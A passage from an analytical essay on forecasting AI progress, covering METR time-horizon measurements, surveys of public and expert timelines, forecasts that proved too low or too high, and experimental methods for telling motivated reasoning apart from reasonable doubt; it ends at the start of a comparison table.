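When there are few hard tasks, the shape of the fitted curve also matters more. METR's statistician tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks and could drop more steeply. A few tasks can also have a large effect. When METR used only its private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this excluded five public AI research tasks on which the model had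 done very well.

Critics made similar complaints about earlier results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where it was measuring the best models of 2025. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Nathan Witkin of New York University considers it impossible to draw meaningful conclusions from METR's results.

Since 2019 the horizon has risen from a few seconds at most to many hours, so being wrong about one model by a factor of two barely changes the overall trend. Even 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 is well above the ceiling of the S-curve. But an error of that size in the most recent models could easily hide the start of a slowdown, or make it look as if one had begun.

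*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, compares four possible paths for AI's ability: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fit the data about equally well. With steady growth, AI would reach a time horizon of one month around September 2028. With accelerating growth, it would do so 8 to 10 months earlier, and with growth that levels off, it would almost never do so.

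METR's data neither show a slowdown nor rule one out. When nobody understands a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the trend should last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted s years has an s/(s + t) chance of lasting another t years. He dates the current trend from 2019, so he would expect it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

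Alexander uses the rule against people who expect an early slowdown, but over longer periods it supports them. In the standard example, computers growing at a constant 50% need another 17 years to catch up, and a seven-year-old trend has only a 29% chance of lasting that long. Its chance of lasting another 50 years is 12%. Someone who knows nothing else about AI should doubt the constant-growth assumption quite strongly. But they should be careful about denying that AI will overtake humans, because the trend could end by speeding up, or by slowing to a rate still above break-even.

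### Task length, test scores and intelligence

All these calculations treat AI's progress as growth in a single quantity. METR measures the length of tasks, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. O'Neill and colleagues project that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, but they extrapolated the length of task that models complete with 80% success. By that reasoning, a person who can plan a ten-year project would be 5,000 times more capable than someone who can plan one lasting 18 hours.

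METR says in its note on limitations that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person longer to fix.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI supports claims about how many times better one model is than another. He points out that if ability were proportional to METR's time horizon, which rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, that step would be a bigger advance than all the progress in history up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone thinks Opus 4.6 improved that much on Opus 4.5.

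Taking the logarithm of the time horizon avoids this absurd result and makes each doubling an equal step, so AI's steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses this logarithmic scale to test whether progress has sped up. The original and logarithmic scales put the models in the same order, and nothing in the data shows which scale is closer to intelligence.

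Other measures have the same difficulty. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, and a yearly growth rate taken from it depends on where Epoch decided to put the zero. GPT-5 scores 150 on the current version but, as Lewis notes, scored 2.7 on an earlier one. If a later model scored 165 on the current version, it would have improved by 10%. Subtracting 100 from every score would change nothing about the models, but the improvement would become 30%.

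A measure can also have a natural zero and still not measure intelligence. If one model beats another in 999 out of 1,000 coding contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1. Lewis accepts that doubling or halving odds is meaningful, but denies that such a model is 1,000 times better at coding. Likewise, doubling the computing power that goes into a model doesn't necessarily double its ability.

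The lack of a common scale for human and AI intelligence is a problem both for the standard example and for anyone who accepts its multiples of intelligence but denies that AI will overtake humans. A break-even growth rate of 14.8% is meaningful only if "1,000 times more intelligent" is. People who think that phrase is meaningless can't also argue that growth will fall below the break-even rate, so they have to state their prediction in other terms.

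### Overtaking one task at a time

To say that machines will overtake humans at a task, people only need to rank them, not say how many times better one is than the other. A machine has overtaken humans when it does the task better than the best human. Lewis himself thinks that test results usually rank models in roughly the right order.

Chess shows that such forecasts can work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in their 1995 textbook. They extended the trend and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They only had to find where the line for computers would cross Kasparov's rating, not how many times better one player was than another. The best programs now never lose to a human, so they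 are indisputably better, even though nobody can say by what multiple.

The general claim that machines will surpass humans then becomes a claim about a long list of tasks. Many of the earlier doubts still apply, since progress on any one task can stall below human level. But progress won't necessarily stall on every task at once, and a doubter has to say on which tasks it will stall and why.

AI's abilities are currently very uneven. METR's note reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. If the horizon for visual computer use also doubles every seven months, it would reach today's software horizon in about three to four years.

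Extrapolation works only for tasks on which somebody can measure steady progress. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, which a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge that nobody has written down. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged its work as a whole than when a program scored it. A doubter can reasonably argue that progress on METR's tasks exaggerates progress on most jobs. To conclude that humans will stay ahead, they would also have to argue that the gap between the two won't close as AI improves.

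## What people forecast and how the forecasts turned out

In the first two studies of his dissertation, Meikle tested whether the public expects too little of AI, and got opposite results.

### Two surveys of the public in 2017

In Study 1, Meikle asked 213 Americans on Mechanical Turk when computers or robots had first been able to do each of 12 tasks, or when they would be able to. Participants could also answer "never". In Meikle's view, computers had clearly done four of the tasks by the time of the study, had arguably done another four, and had clearly not done the remaining four.

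| Task | Year computers did it, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |
| Translate as well as a human | Debatable | 2025 | 15% |
| Write programs comparable to human ones | Debatable | 2030 | 15% |
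| Write news articles that pass as human | Debatable | 2030 | 29% |
| Produce music that passes as human | Debatable | 2030 | 30% |
| Host a game show | Not yet | 2030 | 26% |
| Organise a fundraiser | Not yet | 2050 | 41% |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | Not yet | Never | 52% |
| Found a religion | Not yet | Never | 73% |

For each of the first four tasks, more than half of the participants named a future year or said "never". Meikle concluded that people underestimate what AI can already do, and thought exponential growth bias helped explain this. But the participants may not have heard about recent results. A program called Libratus had beaten four poker professionals earlier that year, and someone who didn't know that had little reason to guess 2017 rather than 2020.

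Two of Meikle's correct answers are also doubtful. Any poker program can win a single game if it gets good cards, so computers had probably beaten professionals long before 2017. For cancer, his main example is that IBM's Watson picked the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, but picking a treatment isn't the same as identifying the type of cancer.

Meikle's reported results could hardly have revealed overestimates of AI. Overestimating it would have meant saying that computers could already do something they couldn't, such as host a game show. Some participants may have said so, but Meikle reports only the medians and the percentages who answered "never". He also asked for 90% confidence intervals but doesn't report them. They would show whether people who answered 2020 were sure that computers couldn't do the task yet.

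The 5–15% who said "never" about something that had already happened look more like people resisting an idea. But when Meikle tested the survey's opening sentence on 32 people, two (6%) misunderstood it, so carelessness or confusion could also explain some of these answers.

In Study 2, Meikle asked 388 Americans one of two questions that AI experts had answered a few years earlier. Meikle expected the Americans to give later dates than the experts, but they gave earlier ones. Some estimated when there would be an even chance of an AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. Others estimated when a computer would have an even chance of passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to convince someone typing to it that it is human. They chose 2030, and the experts had chosen 2040. The laypeople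 were also more confident, giving human-level AI a 90% chance by 2055, while the experts gave it the same chance by 2075.

Meikle accepted that this went against his hypothesis. He lacked the experts' data, so he couldn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. But the laypeople gave earlier dates than even the 21 experts who answered the Turing test question, all of whom were attending a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and probably expected it sooner than most researchers do.

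Someone could expect machines to match a typical worker by 2040 and still resist the idea of machines 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. But an AI that can do most jobs is also threatening, and participants in Study 2 showed no sign of placing its arrival in the distant future.

The forecasts from the two studies are also hard to reconcile. People in Study 2 expected computers to do most human professions by 2040, but people in Study 1 didn't expect them to organise a fundraiser until 2050. These were different people, but Meikle recruited both groups on the same website. Perhaps a concrete task makes people think of what could go wrong, such as a double-booked hall, while "most human professions" is too vague to bring any particular difficulty to mind.

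### The public and the experts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the American public, and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Respondents predicted when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The public's median answer was 2037, much later than the experts' 2030 and the superforecasters' 2028.

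The groups nearly agreed about the near future. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, the experts 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5. (Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open.)

The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. They have the horizon doubling from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, by the end of 2026, and then reaching 8 hours in 2037, which is only one doubling every seven years or so. Even people who ignored compounding should have given an earlier date, because a horizon that gained another 1.5 hours every eight months would pass 8 hours in spring 2029. The experts' answers also imply a sharp slowdown, to one doubling roughly every three years.

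These are medians, so the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Still, the public either expects progress to slow abruptly or doesn't connect the two questions. Someone who imagines eight hours of work as a whole day at the office, with meetings and changing instructions, might well say 2037 without thinking about the trend.

Differences between the surveys could also explain why the public gave earlier dates than experts in one and later dates in the other. Meikle asked about professions and conversation, which everyone knows something about. The institute asked about software tasks on a benchmark that most of the public had presumably never heard of, while many of the experts had probably followed its results for years. Meikle recruited his participants on Mechanical Turk. The institute's public panel consists mostly of especially engaged participants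 in its earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the population.

The surveys also asked different experts. The experts in Meikle's comparison answered between 2009 and 2013, before most of the recent progress. The 2026 panel includes economists, policy researchers and AI scientists, all of whom had seen what language models could do. So nobody can tell from these surveys whether the public became more sceptical, the experts became less so, or the questions made the difference.

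Definitions matter just as much when comparing one group of experts with another. In the 2026 survey, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, five years later than the date for human-level AI in Meikle's comparison. The older question required an AI to match a typical human in most professions, while the newer one required it to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the definitions differ, the later date doesn't mean experts have become less confident in AI.

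The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% around 2057.

The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived once most of its panel agrees that it has, so panellists are partly forecasting one another's opinions. Such questions are easy to misinterpret. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, thanked the institute for revising its first report after critics found an error in how it had handled such a question.

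### Experts who give two dates for one event

AI researchers also give inconsistent answers. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some of them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and tells them to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. It asks others when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

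Occupations are made up of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The automation of all occupations therefore can't come later than the automation of all tasks, and by any given date it must be at least as probable.

The researchers put it decades later. The table shows the date by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Most of the dates for occupations come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts. The most recent ones come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

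| Survey | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026, when the answers were nearly two years old. It had invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, after excluding people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants.

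Each researcher answered about either tasks or occupations, so none contradicted themselves. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the gap is between two groups and also appeared in earlier surveys. But if AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, the groups should have held much the same views, and many researchers would presumably have given incompatible dates if asked both questions.

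The researchers who run the survey don't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the later date as including the time businesses take to adopt the technology. Some respondents may well have understood it that way, although the definition concerns only what machines could do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that researchers may expect people to keep AI out of at least one job. Respondents may also think of the hardest job they know when they read "occupation" and of something short when they read "task".

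Wishful thinking doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations very well. The word "occupations" might meet more resistance than "tasks" because it brings unemployment to mind more readily. But a researcher who accepts that machines will beat humans at every task by 2042 has already accepted the threatening part, and a later date of 2098 for occupations would offer little comfort.

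People can therefore give very inconsistent answers about AI without an obvious motive. Someone in Study 4 who chose a growth rate and then rejected its result may have done what the researchers did and pictured a different future for each question. Inconsistency is evidence of a motive only if it shrinks when the conclusion is harmless, so Meikle's chimpanzee group matters more than people's disagreement with the conclusions their own answers implied.

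AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions from the 2023 survey and gets a median of 2073. This gives both groups some weight but doesn't remove the inconsistency. It also finds that people report the earlier date, 2047 for tasks, far more widely than the later one. Readers who have seen only the earlier date will think AI researchers are more confident than they are.

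Forecasts are again earlier when AGI is defined more loosely. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These percentages add up to 118, so at least 18% of the researchers must have thought a breakthrough necessary and still given an early date.

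### Forecasts that were too low

Nobody can score a forecast for 2042 yet, but some shorter forecasts have come due. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 of its 172 questions to be settled. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what AI went on to achieve:

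| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who was wrong about that would have missed them all, so their forecasts were not as bad as those odds suggest.

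The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. General scepticism about new technology therefore can't explain why the participants' forecasts for AI were too low.

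Wishful thinking may not explain this pattern. People might expect too much of technology they welcome and too little of technology they fear, but it is hard to see why anyone would fear a higher score on a reading test. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. They may have had more faith in the fields they worked in.

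Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. This is weak evidence for extrapolation because, as the institute explains, many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will do well on such questions but badly on questions about AI.

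Experts underestimated AI again in late 2025, when they forecast the best score AI models would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

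The size of that error is uncertain. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the test's problems change over time, so later sets may be harder. A commenter on the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. Because the set is so small, a 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on similar problems runs from about 12% to 62%. The commenter adds that earlier models had solved one problem each and three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The institute nevertheless says that the final result for this question will be at least 33%, so the forecast for 2026 was too low, even if luck raised GPT-5.2's score a little.

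### Forecasts that were too high

Enthusiasts have made mistakes too. In his dissertation, Meikle recalls asking Stuart Russell when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell said he was more pessimistic than most experts and guessed 2025 or 2030. The year 2025 has passed, and humans still drive nearly all the miles. When Meikle asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk the same question, their median answer was 2055. He offered this as an example of the public underestimating how fast technology advances, but 2055 may be the better guess.

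One problem with Russell's forecast is that it depended on more than what AI could do. For self-driving cars to cover 90% of miles driven, regulators would also have to allow them, and Americans would have to replace most of their cars.

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI learns to automate coding and then AI research itself, which sets off an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The group thought this was a little early. They explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median estimate had already moved to 2028.

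The authors later judged that the scenario had been too fast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that they moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

They have since moved back towards their original date. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, said its timelines had shortened slightly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's next update, from November 2026, whose title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

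In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes several other forecasters who brought their dates forward at about the same time, after a new report from METR. He thinks they should have done so months earlier, based on what AI companies were already saying about their internal progress. He puts the chance that an AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. He argues that real work is far messier than benchmarks and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. He finds that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the authors were too quick to return to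 a forecast of 2027.

Forecasts have often changed direction in this way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks individual forecasters, who mostly moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025 and earlier ones again in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 the median was 2033, though this was two years later than it had been a year earlier.

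### What a run of misses can show

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it happens, since one in ten such events should. Suppose the odds that a forecaster is biased are 1 to 4, and that biased forecasters say 10% when the true chance is 40%. An event the forecaster gave a 10% chance is then four times as likely to happen if they are biased as if they aren't. If it happens, the odds of bias rise to 1 to 1. Four such events would raise the odds to 64 to 1 if the events were unrelated, but only to about 1 to 1 if all four depended on the same surprise.

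The first results to come in tend to make sceptics look worse than they are. A question about when AI will win a gold medal can be settled early only if AI wins early, which immediately proves wrong anyone who predicted a later date. People who predicted too early a date can't be proved wrong until that date passes, and the central date of *AI 2027* still hasn't passed.

If forecasts keep missing in the same direction and the forecasters don't adjust, their method is probably at fault. The expert forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro nearly fit this pattern. Two months after the institute published the tournament results in September 2025, a panel of experts again underestimated AI progress. But these experts weren't necessarily the earlier forecasters, and they may not have read the report.

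Forecasters can underestimate AI because they use a faulty method, even if they have no wish for it to fail. Good forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before, which works well for wars and elections. But this method will produce low forecasts for anything that is improving faster than it used to, even when the forecaster wants it to improve. Many of the AI experts who underestimated test scores had presumably hoped for high ones, since they had chosen to work on AI.

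The superforecasters seem willing to change their minds. As a group, they were furthest off about AI in 2022, but by 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points, the experts by 0.20 and the public by only 0.07, even though the public had started with the lowest rating and so had the most room to raise it. The public may have been resisting the news about AI or may just have seen less of it.

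A good forecasting record over three years is weak evidence of who is right about the next thirty. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists and superforecasters debated these threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

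## Tests that separate motivated reasoning from reasonable doubt

People who want only the truth can study the same evidence and still disagree, because they started with different beliefs or trust the source to different degrees. The two groups in that tournament argued for four months and neither changed its mind much, but that alone doesn't prove that either was avoiding the truth.

### Honest distrust and motivated distrust

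Suppose an AI company publishes a report saying that progress shows no sign of slowing. Four people read it and reconsider whether AI will surpass humans by 2060:

| Reader | Probability before | Chance of such a report if AI is on course to surpass humans | Chance of such a report if it isn't | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Dan | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
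| Ben | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Carla | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |

Anna and Dan trust the company equally and both update correctly, but they remain 30 points apart because Dan began with more doubt. Ben thinks companies publish flattering reports whatever is happening, so the report barely changes his mind. Carla would normally trust the company as much as Anna does, but she hates the idea of superior machines, so she looked for reasons to distrust the report until she found some.

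According to *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, for anyone whose wishes distort their beliefs, one can describe an unbiased person who would believe the same things after any evidence. Comparing how sceptics and enthusiasts react to news about AI therefore can't reveal whether their reasoning is motivated. Even if an unbiased person could have reached a sceptic's conclusion, the sceptic's own wishes may still have led them to it.

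Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that this problem affects most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change. In one experiment they discuss, people read that scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans became more convinced, but knowledgeable Republicans didn't change their minds. They may have disliked the message, or just had little trust in climate scientists.

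Even people who move away from a message may be reasoning honestly. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages favouring government action on climate change. None of the messages raised their support, and three lowered it. Druckman and McGrath point out that if you think a speaker is well informed, has interests opposed to yours and is addressing somebody else, it can make sense to do the opposite of what they advise.

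Whether someone is like Ben or like Carla affects what might persuade them. Ben might listen to an evaluator who earns nothing from AI. Carla would probably find fault with that evaluator too, so she would first have to care more about being right or feel less threatened by the conclusion.

Druckman and McGrath claim only that motivated reasoning is hard to detect, not that it is rare. They describe one study that came closer to detecting it by changing people's goals. Participants read about an American energy law, in some cases with an endorsement from one of the parties. Those who had to justify their position on the law ignored the endorsement. Without that instruction, people supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. However, some participants had to justify their choice of party instead, which may have encouraged them to cheer for it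 rather than say what they believed.

### Changing only what the evidence means for a person's side

In *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan proposes giving everyone the same evidence and changing only what it implies about their side. If people then weigh the evidence differently, he attributes the difference to motivated reasoning.

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes one of Kahan's experiments, in which people took a short reasoning test. He told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher on it, which implied that those people are more open-minded, and told others that sceptics score higher. Participants on the left thought the test more valid when told that people who accept climate change score higher, and those on the right thought it more valid when told that sceptics do.

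Kahan considers several common designs invalid. One tests whether people keep their opinion after reading contrary evidence, but those who do may hold it less firmly than before, or may have already heard the evidence. Another gives each side a different piece of contrary evidence and compares how much they change their minds, but one piece may be stronger. For example, if a sceptic is unmoved by METR's graph and an enthusiast is unmoved by an essay on S-curves, we can't tell which of them is more biased.

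He also distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, which he defines as giving evidence more weight when it fits what one already believes. Someone who has always thought computers were stupid may dismiss a report of a clever one without caring whether computers are clever. Kahan suggests testing people on new issues, where they have no earlier beliefs. AI raises many such issues. Few people, for example, have an opinion about how well it will design enzymes in 2030.

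On familiar issues, though, changing what the evidence implies about a person's side also changes how well it fits their beliefs. Tappin and colleagues point out that this makes results like Kahan's ambiguous. Someone who already thinks the other side is closed-minded has an honest reason to doubt a test that indicates otherwise.

### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

To avoid this problem, Tappin and colleagues measured what people believed before they saw any evidence. They showed 501 Americans 16 political statements, such as that average wages rose during Barack Obama's last four years as president. Participants gave the probability that each statement was true, then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two-thirds of the time. Later they judged every statement again.

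Bayes' rule gives the answer they should have reached. Someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to

(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75

If she says 80%, she has overshot by five points. A motivated person should overshoot when the signal suits their party and undershoot when it doesn't.

The 1,004 participants in a second study knew only that the signals were right more often than not, and they estimated how reliable the signals were. Tappin and colleagues used each person's estimate to calculate how far that person should have moved. Someone who started at 70%, saw TRUE and thought 80% of signals were right should have moved to about 90%, or to 74% if they thought only 55% were right.

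Neither study found much political bias. People who did well on a reasoning test came closer to the correct answer, which counts against the idea that clever people are just better at defending what they want to believe.

Motivated reasoning may still be common elsewhere. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that none of their statements concerned a bitterly contested issue like gun control. The single word TRUE also gave participants little to argue against. The second study would have missed people like Carla because it took their reported trust as given, even if their wishes had lowered it.

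Tappin and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Kunda, in which women read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. The heavy coffee drinkers criticised the research more than other people did, but still considerably raised their estimates of their own risk. Someone who finds fault with every graph of AI progress may likewise be expecting more from AI each year, which researchers will miss if they record only the criticism.

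### Messages that should change nobody's trust

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, gets round the problem with messages that tell an unbiased person nothing about whether to trust their source. One of his questions told people that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Obama took office, and asked for the figure in 2016. It went as follows:

1. The participant gives a median guess, a number that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose they say 60.
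2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. True News is always right and Fake News is always wrong. The source states whether the answer is greater or less than 60.
3. The participant, who doesn't know which source the computer picked, estimates the chance that it was True News.

Suppose the message is "greater". True News sends it if the answer is above 60, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 60. The participant has just said that these are equally likely, so the message gives no evidence about which source sent it. The same is true of "less". The guess of 60 already reflects the participant's beliefs about crime, so those beliefs give no reason to trust one message more than the other.

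Someone who wants the figure to be high may nevertheless trust "greater" more than "less". Thaler represents this as

log odds of True News after the message = log odds before + φm

where m is how much more the person wants the message to be true than false, and φ is how strongly wishes affect their judgment. An unbiased person has a φ of zero.

Thaler ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 987 Americans who had passed his attention checks. Accurate guesses and judgments of the sources improved their chances of winning $10. Nine topics were political, including crime, climate change, refugees and racial discrimination. Participants also estimated how well they had done compared with other people, and answered neutral questions such as the latitude of the centre of the country.

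On the political topics, people thought a message favouring their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than one that didn't (standard error 0.6). The effect was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among strong partisans. Trust in neutral messages fell in between, so people were both too trusting of welcome news and too suspicious of unwelcome news. Thaler confirmed the results with a new sample a year later.

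Half of the participants guessed the number again after the message, and they followed messages that favoured their party more often than messages that didn't. They weren't just showing loyalty to their party, because people doing only that would already have done it in their first guess.

The effect is modest. The nine-point gap means the odds people gave for True News were about 1.45 times as high after a welcome message as after an unwelcome one. By comparison, the company's report multiplied Anna's odds by four.

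### Bad news may not be enough

People don't resist all bad news. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) used the same method in later experiments, with over 1,500 participants, on topics such as infant mortality and childhood leukaemia survival. Nearly everyone wants to hear that more children survive, but participants trusted good news 0.2 points less than bad news (standard error 0.7), which is effectively no difference. In the same research, they trusted news that suited their party 5.3 points more, and news that they had done better than they expected 8.5 points more.

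Thaler concludes that good news affects beliefs only when something more personal is also involved, such as self-image or group loyalty. Meikle assumes that people resist the idea of AI surpassing humans because they find it unpleasant. If Thaler is right, this explanation works only if they also take the idea personally. A translator might well take it personally when a machine translates better than she does. It is less clear that people feel as loyal to humanity as to a political party, since they rarely encounter a rival group to humanity.

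### Using Thaler's test on AI

Nobody seems to have used Thaler's design to study beliefs about AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports a related finding, that people expect those they know well to use AI chatbots for writing messages much less than Americans in general do. The paper suggests this is because they want to think well of their friends. But people also know more about their friends' habits than about strangers', and a simple comparison can't separate the two explanations.

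Thaler's design needs a number that the researcher already knows, so a researcher can't use it to ask how capable AI will be in 2060. But they could ask people to guess the median date that AI researchers gave, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, for machines that are better and cheaper than humans at every task. The answer is 2047. Suppose someone guesses 2060 and then gets a message that the answer is earlier. If they dread superior machines and motivated reasoning affects them, they should be too ready to think that message came from Fake News, and too ready to believe a message that the answer is later.

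A researcher would need many questions and participants, because one suspicious answer could be a whim. The researcher would also need to ask people beforehand which answer they would prefer, since some hope for an early date. People also like round numbers, so someone who writes 2050 may really think an earlier date more likely, and would then have an honest reason to trust "earlier" more. Asking for neutral dates, such as when a bridge opened, would show how often rounding has this effect.

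Exponential growth bias wouldn't affect the result. It might make someone guess a date far too late, but they would still think the true date equally likely to fall before or after it. Their guess would also already reflect any reasonable doubt about AI. If people consistently trusted the messages they preferred, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning.

Detecting motivated reasoning in people who doubt that AI will surpass humans wouldn't show how much of their existing doubt came from it. In Thaler's political experiment, differences in how much people favoured one party's messages explained 13% of the variation in their beliefs. That was more than the 7% explained by age, income, education and other non-political characteristics combined, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

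### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts in seven tests. The predictions assume that only one cause is at work:

| Test | Growth bias | Motivated reasoning | Reasonable doubt | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
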